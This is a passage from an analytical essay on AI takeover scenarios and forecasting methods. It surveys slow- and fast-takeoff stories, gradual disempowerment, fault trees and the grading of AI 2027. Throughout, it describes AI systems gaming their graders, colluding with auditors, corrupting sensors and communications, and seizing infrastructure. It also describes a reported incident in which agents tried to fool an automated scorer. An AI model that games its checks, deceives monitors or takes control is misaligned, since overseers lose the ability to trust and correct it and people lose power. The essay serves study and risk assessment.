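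| AI takeover within a year | His overall view in November | Nearer 10 percent than 1 |
| AI takeover within a year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | Well above 10 percent |
| Superintelligence within a year | Development does not slow down | About a third |
| Sustained acceleration of AI progress | None stated | About two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier |
| Catastrophic loss of control | His overall view in September | 4 percent in one year, 15 percent in three |

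El Diario de Sonora reported his coin-flip forecast without its condition, which makes it sound much worse than it is. He hopes the real risk is much lower, though he still calls it exceptionally high with realistic policies. He also said that any such number is only a subjective opinion.

His one-year estimate may not have gone up much in the autumn. September's 4 percent is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent as a ratio, though not in absolute terms, and "catastrophic loss of control" may not mean quite the same as "takeover". But the November figures are still alarming if taken literally. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, and the chance of superintelligence in that time is at most a third, then a 10 percent risk of takeover implies at least a 30 percent chance that superintelligence, if it arrives, leads to a takeover almost immediately.

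### Would a swarm keep going?

The least certain part of Christiano's account is how control spreads from one captured company to the whole world. thezvi thinks this is probably where many people stop believing it, and lists several ways the process could end early. The agents could get their high scores and stop seeking more control. They could decide that the next step was too risky. People could notice while the damage was still easy to repair.

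The July incident supports these doubts, since the agents cared mostly about passing a test. In his introduction to the lectures, Wiblin says the two main things missing from the incident were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely.

The reply, which thezvi accepts, is that agents don't need to want control of the world for its own sake. On this view, if agents control their own grading, people threaten that control, and the surest way to protect it is to leave people unable to interfere. This is the instrumental convergence argument again, and Thorstad's doubts about it still apply. An agent can often protect its score more easily by hiding than by fighting a government.

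The risk also depends on the number of incidents. Suppose there are twenty incidents a year in which agents capture part of a company's systems, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of escalating. The chance that at least one escalates within the year is about 33 percent. If companies learn enough from each incident to cut the chance per incident to 0.5 percent, the yearly chance falls to about 10 percent. So even if thezvi's milder endings are far more likely in any one case, the overall risk could be high unless companies fix the causes quickly.

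### Which routes recur, and which need speed?

| Route | Brain in a box | Shulman | *AI 2027*, race ending | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI development | The system improves itself | AI systems guard one another | Agent-4 designs its successor | Agents capture their own grading |
| Hacking | A way out of confinement | The first step, and later the way to infrastructure | A minor part | The way into the company and across the internet |
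| Help from people | One person mixes the vials | Governments accept deals | Leaders trust AI advice | Allies join, and opponents quarrel |
| Machines | New molecular machines | Robot armies | Factories that governments approve | Drones and robots |
| Weapons of mass killing | A surprise attack | A deterrent | The last step | New weapons as one advantage |

Control of AI development appears in all four accounts, though Carlsmith's list has no separate entry for it. It resembles capability enhancement, but it also determines what goals the next systems will have and whether people can trust tests of those systems. All four accounts also include some human help. Money hardly matters in any of them, presumably because systems that can hack computers or advise governments can get what they need without buying it.

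The surprise attack with a new technology depends most on speed. It works only if the system can invent and build something before anyone else understands it, and slower growth would give rivals time to make the same discovery. Capturing a company from within can take agents only days at any stage, but fast growth makes it more likely that they will be very capable before the company has learned to stop them.

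AI systems don't need fast growth to make deals with governments, become trusted advisers or build robot factories, and all three would be easier to arrange over decades. In these scenarios, a fast takeoff mostly changes the order in which the systems use the different routes to power. They first use the quick digital routes to remove or win over everyone who could overtake them, and can then spend years on the slower routes.

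## How do people lose power in the scenarios of slow growth and many systems?

In slow-growth scenarios, AI systems gain power mostly by doing work that people want done. People hand over one decision after another, often for good reasons, and find out much later that they can't take them back. These accounts assume that many systems spread through the economy over several years, though a slow takeoff might still have a single winner. In some accounts, no AI system ever intends a takeover.

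### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a much slower loss of control than the runaway swarm in his later lectures. The first part starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can have an AI system try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no one can quickly tell whether the help was good.

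A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. If crime rises by 20 percent but half the victims who would have reported it don't, reported crime falls by 40 percent. An AI system that people reward for lowering this number will use whichever method lowers it more.

At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. But as the economy becomes more complicated, they need AI to check the measures, and they have to judge that AI by something measurable too. Companies increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors own valuable shares, but their advisers only convince them that their money is having an effect. A government that slows these changes falls behind its rivals.

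People keep their offices and property throughout, and for a while they get richer. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that something has gone wrong. This makes it hard to say when the drift would count as an AI takeover. Much of it resembles corporate lobbying, which people have sometimes defeated. The drift becomes a takeover only when people can no longer correct the measures, and they might not notice when that happens.

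### Useful systems that fail together

The second part of *What failure looks like* adds systems that seek influence. Training favours whatever scores well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to score well, since developers will then give it more to do. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. It might do so often, because influence is useful for many different goals and few of them match what developers intend. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system may end up with roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

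At first, these systems make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice, so people consult them more. Occasionally one misbehaves openly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people are good at stopping such failures early, they may never see one big enough to persuade them to take expensive action.

Meanwhile, people lose the ability to manage without automation. Suppose a country has enough trained staff to run 30 percent of its power stations by hand. The staff can cope if software failures stop 20 percent of the stations, but if failures stop 80 percent, the country loses half its electricity even with all the staff working.

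Christiano expects the final breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in conditions their training didn't cover, which makes conditions stranger for the rest and causes more failures. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating because they have more to gain from controlling whatever comes next. They don't need a common plan, since the crisis gives them all the same opportunity.

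People could also lose power quietly. Military leaders might give an order that their automated forces ignore, then find that the forces they send to deal with this also ignore their orders.

These scenarios require AI systems to be in wide use before things go wrong. Christiano notes that a faster takeoff makes broad deployment less likely, and that the same problems might then arise inside a single AI laboratory. His 2026 lectures describe a similar case.

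### A world that only looks safe

People are more careful in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano. Outer alignment is the problem of training an AI system towards a goal its developers really want. In this story, every system pursues the goal its training rewarded, which is to make things look good to people on every check, including checks they make later.

The loss of power begins with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, design robots, choose which companies to finance and help the army decide which drones to buy. People soon can't follow the systems' reasoning, so they judge the systems by results, such as whether savings grow and cities survive in war games.

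Some AI systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt its communications so everything seems fine. People respond with penalties for fraud discovered later, auditors to check the auditors, satellites, and hundreds of extra cameras, and these fixes work for a long time.

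Eventually AI systems also design, build and maintain the checks. People can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. They train some AI auditors to be more sceptical, but these auditors always report a danger and can never demonstrate it in terms people understand. Because the auditors warn every time, their warnings carry no information, and people stop listening. People could still shut everything down for a while, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

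In the end, the systems get perfect reports by taking over the sensors. They hack some and destroy others, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This takeover is deliberate, but until then the systems had only been doing what people trained them to do.

The motive is fairly realistic, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days in July 2026 trying to fool an automated scorer. It is much more doubtful that many systems with different jobs would all go along with seizing the sensors. Christiano did not present the story as his best guess. He expected alignment to be somewhat easier, society less competent, and the outcome better than in the story. He guessed that the most rapid changes would take 3 to 30 years, and the story assumes about three. If they took 30, people would have far more time to solve the problem, and AI could help them.

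### Companies that run themselves

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes how humanity could die out without any single person or AI system causing it. In his main story, the Production Web, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they negotiate faster, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

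These companies are hard to stop because they sell people many cheap goods. Regulators can't follow the digital currencies that the companies use among themselves, and they don't find the harm to consumers that competition law looks for. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies can defend their industrial plants. Industry then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

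In other versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves to keep up. The ending is the same because competition rewards every company that automates. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. If he is right, making one company's AI safe or closing that company down won't be enough. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

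How long this would take depends on growth rates. Suppose fully automated companies start with 1 percent of the world's output, and all other companies grow by 3 percent a year. If the automated companies grow by 20 percent a year, they will produce half of all output after about 30 years. If they double every year, they will reach half in about seven years.

Critch also describes a much faster version, the "flash economy". On day 1, a company releases a digital currency and free software that bargains on its own. By day 60, dozens of automated organisations are using it to broker deals. The organisations learn to predict human institutions and publish true but damaging information about companies through anonymous news sites. By day 150, they have arrangements with almost every major company. Within six months they are building mines and factories, and by the end of the year they are giving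 away 100,000 houses a day. Early in the second year, they persuade every nuclear power to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of the leaders. Three of the organisations then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

This version is hard to believe. Each factory builds five more a day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if the materials lasted. The organisations also design most of their machines in about a month, with no apparent delay for testing. But the ending is a useful warning against relying on competition between AI systems to protect people, since the three organisations avoid a war by dividing the planet into sectors.

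The five stories differ in who ends up with power and how they get it:

| Story | Early on | Later | At the end | Main routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift towards measurable goals | Officials and managers | AI advisers shape what they see | No one in particular | Social influence, money |
| Cascade of failures | Owners and officials | They depend on automation | Influence-seeking systems | Money, automated infrastructure |
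| Captured sensors | People who judge by results | AI systems check other AI systems | Systems that control the sensors | Secrecy, hacking, automated infrastructure |
| Production Web | Managers and boards | Boards that can't follow the business | Automated companies | Money, automated infrastructure |
| Flash economy | Companies and their software | Automated organisations with many human partners | Three factory builders | Money, social influence, threats |

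Only the drift and the Production Web can happen without a system that intends to take power. The Production Web still requires the companies to have goals that their shareholders would reject if they understood those goals.

### Why institutions look after people

People have influence over the economy, culture and the state partly because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people take them up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken this dependence on people without any sudden jump in capability. On this view, people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what it was told. Co-author David Duvenaud discussed the argument with Wiblin in August 2025.

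A state that taxes AI output shows how this might work. Suppose wages in a country are 60 and income from AI and other capital is 40, and the state taxes both at 30 percent. Wages then fall by 10 percent a year for ten years, while the other income grows by 20 percent a year:

| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 21 |
| Income from AI and other capital | 40 | 248 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 81 |
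| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 8% |

At the start, a general strike would cost the state at least 60 percent of its revenue while it lasted. Ten years later, it might cost only 8 percent. The state also has less financial reason to invest in people by then. At the start, a training programme that raises wages by a tenth brings in 1.8 times its cost in extra tax, but ten years later it brings in only about 0.6 times its cost.

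The state in this example is almost three times as rich, so it can easily afford the programme. But the state no longer needs to fund it, and people have to rely on their votes or on the government's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. Some of these states treat their citizens badly, but Norway has remained democratic despite its large oil income. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so a country's starting point probably matters a lot.

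When people lose power in one area, they can lose it in the others too. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that no longer needs taxpayers may find it easier to ignore protests. People may not object if they get most of their news and advice from AI systems controlled by those companies or that government. Laws that favour automation then reduce wages further.

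Culture may be the least familiar part of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a rough set of notes on the paper, praises its point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, because a society that failed to do so would have lost out to its neighbours. Once AI does the work, a culture could spread even if it was very bad for the people in it.

### Would owners and voters still be in charge?

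People would still own the automated companies, and voters could still tax them. If the companies do what their shareholders want, the profits go to people, who can spend them as they like. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* agrees with Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not really an existential threat by itself.

This objection is strong, but it applies more to owners than to everyone else. People who own no shares would depend on their votes, and governments that control automated police and armies could ignore an election more safely than governments that need human soldiers. The result might be rule by a few rich people or officials, which would be terrible for most people but would not be an AI takeover.

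Owners' share of wealth could also shrink without anyone stealing from them. Suppose two equally large companies earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other pays half its earnings to its shareholders and so grows by 10 percent a year. After 30 years, the first company owns about 93 percent of their combined wealth. The second is still more than 17 times as large as when it started, so its shareholders are very well off as long as somebody enforces their property rights. In Christiano's and Critch's stories, AI systems have taken over much of that enforcement or have made it impossible.

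Another objection is that loyal AI assistants would warn their owners. If a minister asked her assistant where automation was leading and it told her that people would lose control, she could ask what to do about it. This seems right if the assistants are loyal, and it is a good reason to think that solving alignment would remove much of the danger. But an honest assistant might also tell her that her country would fall behind its neighbours if it slowed down alone. She would need an agreement with them, which AI could help to negotiate but couldn't make them want. Some people would also prefer not to ask their assistants where automation was leading.

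Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how much people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises their account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people organising against it. Jedlička thinks it is implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before such AI exists.

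The history of technology partly supports him, since people have often shaped or resisted inventions. But opposition can fail or make things worse. Christiano's story includes popular movements for reform, but they are mostly misdirected. A violent conflict over AI might also be the kind of crisis that sets off the cascade he describes.

### Is there time for a slow loss of control?

A gradual loss of power takes years, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time for it. Software improves a thousandfold in under a year and a half in the simple feedback model with r = 1.5. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, because people voluntarily give AI more and more power. He adds that things could go wrong earlier and more dramatically.

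Even a short slow phase could matter, because it would give a hostile system more to seize and leave fewer people able to do the work by hand. A sudden takeover attempt after five years of such changes would probably meet less resistance than the same attempt today.

Businesses are adopting AI quickly, but adoption is still far from complete. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, half of American firms would use it in a little under five years. Even then, a firm that uses AI for something may still need all its staff. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.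 But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

Early signs suggest that some workers are becoming less necessary. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. For the tax example to come true, wages across the economy would have to fall for years while output grew. Governments would also have to give AI systems much of the work of courts, police and armies, and people would have to lose the practical ability to take that work back.

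The AI companies are much further along. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. The exact figures are uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If AI companies automate their own research years before the rest of the economy catches up, people could lose control of AI development while they still run nearly everything else.

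## How are such scenarios built, and how well have they held up?

Researchers build takeover scenarios in several ways, from simple tables to month-by-month stories and role-play games. These methods reveal possibilities and hidden assumptions, but none gives reliable probabilities. The best-known scenario writers have forecast the pace of AI progress fairly well, though *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. Events have tested the takeover parts of their stories much less.

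### Crossing a few variables

The simplest method is to pick a few features that seem to matter and sort scenarios by them. In 2021, two researchers sorted seven takeover scenarios by the speed of AI progress, the number of systems, and whether the misalignment was outer (developers train the system towards the wrong goal) or inner (the system learns a different goal from the one they trained it towards).

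| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Either |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| Drift towards measurable goals | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Captured sensors | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Cascade of failures | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Slow takeoff with one winner (Kokotajlo, 2019) | Slow | One | Either |

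"Fast" here means a sudden jump that no one would have expected from earlier trends, so it is closer to a discontinuous takeoff than to a merely quick one.

Three features with two values each give eight combinations, and the seven scenarios cover all of them except fast growth with many systems and inner misalignment. Shulman's 2023 account and *AI 2027* come close to it, since both involve very many copies that acquired their goals by accident. Such a table is probably most useful for finding gaps like this.

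Three of the scenarios share a cell in the table because they combine slow growth, many systems and outer misalignment, but their AI systems' goals differ in how badly they fit what people want. Companies that maximise output start using up farmland and water as soon as nobody can stop them, whereas systems that try to look good on every check have to wait until they can fool the checks. Cruder goals cause trouble earlier and give people more warning shots, so a scenario with crude goals also has to explain why people carry on regardless.

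A table of famous scenarios may also miss a lot. In a survey from about the same time, AI safety and governance researchers estimated that the "brain in a box" scenario and Christiano's two stories from 2019 covered only about half of the existential catastrophes AI might cause.

### Combining many yes-or-no questions

The three features leave out treaties, open models and rivalry between states. Morphological analysis can include them because it lists many variables and considers every combination of their values. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used it in *Advanced AI* to write five scenarios, which differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where they work, has published the method in detail.

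The team started with 25 variables and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. One is whether AI agents can speed up all AI research and development at least threefold. Another is whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others. The nine questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers.

The team then looked for sets of two or three answers that made no sense together or didn't matter. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not see enough at stake. It also saw little point in asking whether anyone had solved alignment in a world without automated AI research. The four rules the Centre gives as examples would together cut the 512 combinations to 210. The team used its judgement to narrow the remaining combinations to about ten storylines, then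 revised these with comments from 20 outside experts.

Rules like these can remove too much. Unless there is an international agreement, one rule excludes scenarios in which a developer is a year ahead of everyone else while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. But both could be true if the front-runner were Chinese. The team also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers. The remaining scenarios are therefore not a fair sample of what might happen, and the Centre sensibly gives no likelihoods.

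Adding variables quickly makes the method unmanageable. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk* proposes 13 variables with 43 possible values in total. If the values are spread evenly across the variables, there are about five million combinations.

One of the five scenarios, the Plateau, already looks wrong about the main trend. In it, AI progress levels off by late 2026 as data runs short and investors lose interest, but progress has continued and has probably sped up at Anthropic. The scenario was more accurate about one detail, that AI systems would learn to trick the software that grades them. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents tried to do this in July.

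GO-Science, the British government's science office, describes the scenarios in its *AI Scenarios 2030* as tools for testing policies, not as predictions. That is a reasonable way to use the Centre's scenarios too.

### Telling the story step by step

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, with each period a forecast of what would probably happen after the last. It gives numbers for each stage, such as how many copies of a model are running and how much they speed up research. Working in dated, quantified steps makes it harder to skip awkward ones. For example, if robots are a route to power, a dated story has to include who builds them and how long the AI systems must wait for them, details that a table of routes can leave out.

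But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has 20 independent details, each 90 percent likely, the chance that all are right is about 12 percent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes this trade-off and says AI 2027 was meant to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He thinks a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely.

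Readers may mistake the title for a firm prediction. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, meaning he thought events were equally likely to come sooner or later. By publication, his median had moved to 2028.

### Playing it out

In a role-play game, several people decide what happens, and they can come up with moves that a single author would not. In Intelligence Rising, which the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin helped develop, players act for governments and AI companies and choose which technologies to pursue. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs exercises in which someone also plays the AI systems. It held about 25 of these while preparing the scenario.

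Games are most informative about how people might react. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, mentions a set of exercises from 2024. Players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had. This suggests that vague definitions could cause real trouble in a crisis.

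Games are much weaker evidence about what AI systems would do. If the AI systems betray their developers in three games out of ten, that is because the people playing them chose to or the rules required it. Players also know that nobody will die if they take a risk. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin accepts that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but he thinks such methods can still reduce surprises and give people a common language for discussing what they want.

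### Working back from the disaster

Engineers use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the events that could combine to cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a superintelligence that gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

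- An AI system can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build a system able to start this process.
- Containment fails.
- People try to give the system safe goals and fail, or don't try.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the system from causing harm.

Because the tree joins these conditions with AND, people can prevent the catastrophe by preventing any one of them. Lower in the tree, OR joins alternative causes. A takeoff may be fast or slow, for instance, and either kind may come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. The tree also shows where a safety measure might help. Barrett and Baum suggest that technology to enhance human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one, which would be over too soon.

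AND and OR are easy to confuse, and the choice between them can greatly change the estimated risk. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. They then write that the system gains its advantage if takeoff happens *and* nobody contains the result. If each safeguard has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, the first version gives a 36 percent chance of disaster and the second gives 4 percent. The second makes more sense, because a contained superintelligence has not gained the advantage. Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum write "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one safety measure would be enough.

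They deliberately give no probabilities. Their tree requires a self-improving system that becomes able to dominate the world, so it fits a brain in a box much better than a gradual loss of control. The Production Web would not appear in it.

### How the arithmetic misleads

People who assign probabilities to such conditions usually multiply them. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5 percent was the product of six probabilities: 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Raising both 40 percent figures to 60 percent would have made the estimate about 12 percent.

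A chain of likely steps can look unlikely as a whole. Multiplying the probabilities of six steps gives 26 percent if each is 80 percent likely, and 53 percent if each is 90 percent likely. This method is right only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, if AI agents have taken over a company's computers without anyone noticing, the company is probably bad at detecting such things, so the agents' next step is more likely to go unnoticed too. Someone who estimates each step separately and multiplies will then get too low an answer.

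Splitting a step in two can also lower the final estimate. Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of escaping, and an analyst divides the escape into finding a way out and using it. If the analyst gives each part 80 percent out of habit, the estimated chance of escape falls to 64 percent, although nothing about the system has changed.

Alternative routes cause the opposite error. If three independent routes to takeover each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent. But if all three succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10 percent. Their outcomes might be linked in this way if every route depended on whether the developer could detect a misaligned model before using it widely.

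Most real cases combine steps and routes. For example, there might be three routes with six steps each, where every step is 80 percent likely. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 percent. If they share the first five steps and differ only in the last, it is about 33 percent. So two people can agree on the probability of every step and still get very different totals. They should probably focus more on which steps the routes share than on the individual numbers.

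### A small grid with signs to watch for

Scenarios are more useful if they indicate what people would see beforehand. Like the 2021 table, the grid below crosses the speed of AI progress with the number of advanced systems. It also lists one sign for each case and one against it, chosen by judgement from the scenarios and incidents so far.

| Case | Likeliest routes | Early sign | Sign against |
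|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, one system | Capability enhancement, hacking, seized compute | One developer's unreleased models pull further ahead of all rivals | Rivals match each advance within a few months |
| Fast growth, many systems | Coordination, hacking, control of their own grading | Agents on separate tasks share access that nobody gave them | Agents regularly report each other |
| Slow growth, one system | Money, automated infrastructure, influence over one government | One company's share of AI computing power rises year after year | Followers steadily close the gap |
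| Slow growth, many systems | Social influence, money, automated infrastructure | Organisations can no longer do essential work without AI | Regular drills show that they still can |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed the early sign of the scenario with fast growth and many systems, and investigators found no agent that reported the others. The evidence for a single leader is mixed. Anthropic seems to have sped up more than the field as a whole, but OpenAI's models had solved the hardest hacking test by December. It is too soon to say much about the slow-growth scenarios because most American firms do not use AI yet.

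The July incident does not count as a successful prediction for this grid, because the signs were chosen after the incident. A sign is also informative only if it is more likely in one case than in the others. Suppose someone gives each of the four cases a 25 percent chance, and a sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing in one case and a 30 percent chance in each of the others. Seeing the sign should raise the probability of the first case from 25 to 40 percent, which leaves a 60 percent chance that one of the other three is correct.

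### Kokotajlo's story of the years to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years of AI. His later co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right", before listing some exceptions.

Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen.

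Alexander was promoting a new scenario by the same writer, so he is not a neutral judge. We also can't easily tell how surprising the story was in 2021. People who followed language models closely may have expected much of it. If so, its success mainly shows that the trends they were following continued. Still, many other forecasters did much worse. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on several benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. They also cite a study of 95 older predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

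The success of the 2021 story is evidence that Kokotajlo is good at predicting what AI systems will be able to do. The story stops before any takeover, so it provides little evidence about whether he is right that AI systems would seize power.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

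In the story, Agent-4 reaches about fifty times the normal speed of research in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, reaching that speed would take about 45 months, until the end of 2028. This adjustment is crude because most of the story's speed comes from AI progress speeding up further AI research. A small early delay could grow into a much longer one, or the feedback could start on time and make up for the delay.

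The authors' lowest grade, 17 percent for progress in uplift (how much AI speeds up AI research), was partly due to a mistake about the starting point. One of them explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the score mostly reflected a change of mind about the level of uplift, not its growth. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them faster. The AI Futures Project later conceded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that uplift in late 2025 was about the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year.

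A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose forecasters estimate that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and predict that this will rise to 1.5 in a year. A year later, they learn that the starting figure was actually 1.05 and the current one is 1.25. The speedup rose by 0.05 from their mistaken estimate, or 17 percent of the predicted 0.3, but by 0.2 from the true starting point, or 67 percent.

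Revenue and company valuations came closer to the forecast. A reader at Second Thoughts took the grades to mean that AI companies' revenue was 80 percent of what was predicted. The reply was that this figure averaged revenue with valuations, and that revenue alone was ahead of the prediction.

The authors graded their own predictions, which is a reason for caution. But many of the predictions were specific enough for others to check, and the authors used their original estimate of uplift, which made their score look worse.

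The grades also cover only 2025, and the pace seems to have risen since. METR's estimates imply that by October 2026 AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.8, between the story's figures for Agent-1 (1.5) and for Agent-3 in March 2027 (four). These figures are not strictly comparable, but they are close enough that the slow pace of 2025 alone is not a good reason to dismiss the scenario.

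According to Sarma and colleagues, in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. In his 2026 debate with Erdil, he gave more than a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which suggests that he has moved part of the way back. However, the two estimates may not be for quite the same event.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's rival forecast, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. With a year to go, both predictions already look doubtful. An attack by 700 AI agents on another company seems fairly scary, and AI now does a good deal of the work of improving AI at Anthropic. Whether that counts as "meaningful" self-improvement depends on the definition, which the forecast should have given so that it could be checked.

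### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when AI systems would outperform the best human programmers. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of it. One of his main objections was to the assumption, used in part of the model, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes T months, all later doublings together take another 9T. With T at four months, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months. A model that begins with a horizon of one hour reaches tasks of one working month after about 22 months, and one that begins with a horizon of one minute gets there after about 30 months. If every doubling took four months, the lower starting point would delay the second model by almost two years instead of about eight months. The result therefore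 depends much more on the assumption that doubling times shrink than on the data on present systems.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the idea that doublings get shorter. A system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so if such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling allows. This is a fair argument that doublings will eventually get shorter, but it does not show that they have started to, or that 10 percent is the right amount. The AI Futures Project published a substantially revised model in December 2025.

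The critique weakens the case for particular dates much more than the case for the story.

### What a good forecast of pace shows about takeover

If *AI 2027* is right about the pace of progress, a takeover becomes more likely to the extent that speed makes one easier. For example, someone might think fast and slow progress are equally likely, and put the chance of a takeover at 40 percent if progress is fast and 10 percent if it is slow. Their overall estimate would be 25 percent, rising to 40 percent once progress had proved to be fast.

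But fast progress does not confirm the 40 percent estimate. Someone who thinks fast progress carries only a 2 percent risk would have predicted the same benchmark scores and revenues. To decide between the two estimates, we need evidence about how AI systems behave when they could gain power, how often developers catch them trying to gain it, and what people do next.

Such evidence is harder to grade. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can score the claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. That is slightly too strong, since the July incident was informative without being a catastrophe. The incident supports the part of *AI 2027* in which training rewards success more reliably than good conduct and the systems treat rules as obstacles. But the agents were mostly trying to pass a test, so it does not support the part in which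 the systems make long-term plans against people.

The takeover part of these scenarios is also hard to test. A year without a takeover fits both the view that AI systems are safe and the view that misaligned ones are waiting to act. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody left in a position to check the forecast.

### What the methods still lack

The RAND review examines forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AI models drafted most of its text and the researchers checked it, so it is more useful as a guide to the literature than as independent evidence. Its main criticisms of these forecasts apply at least as strongly to takeover scenarios.

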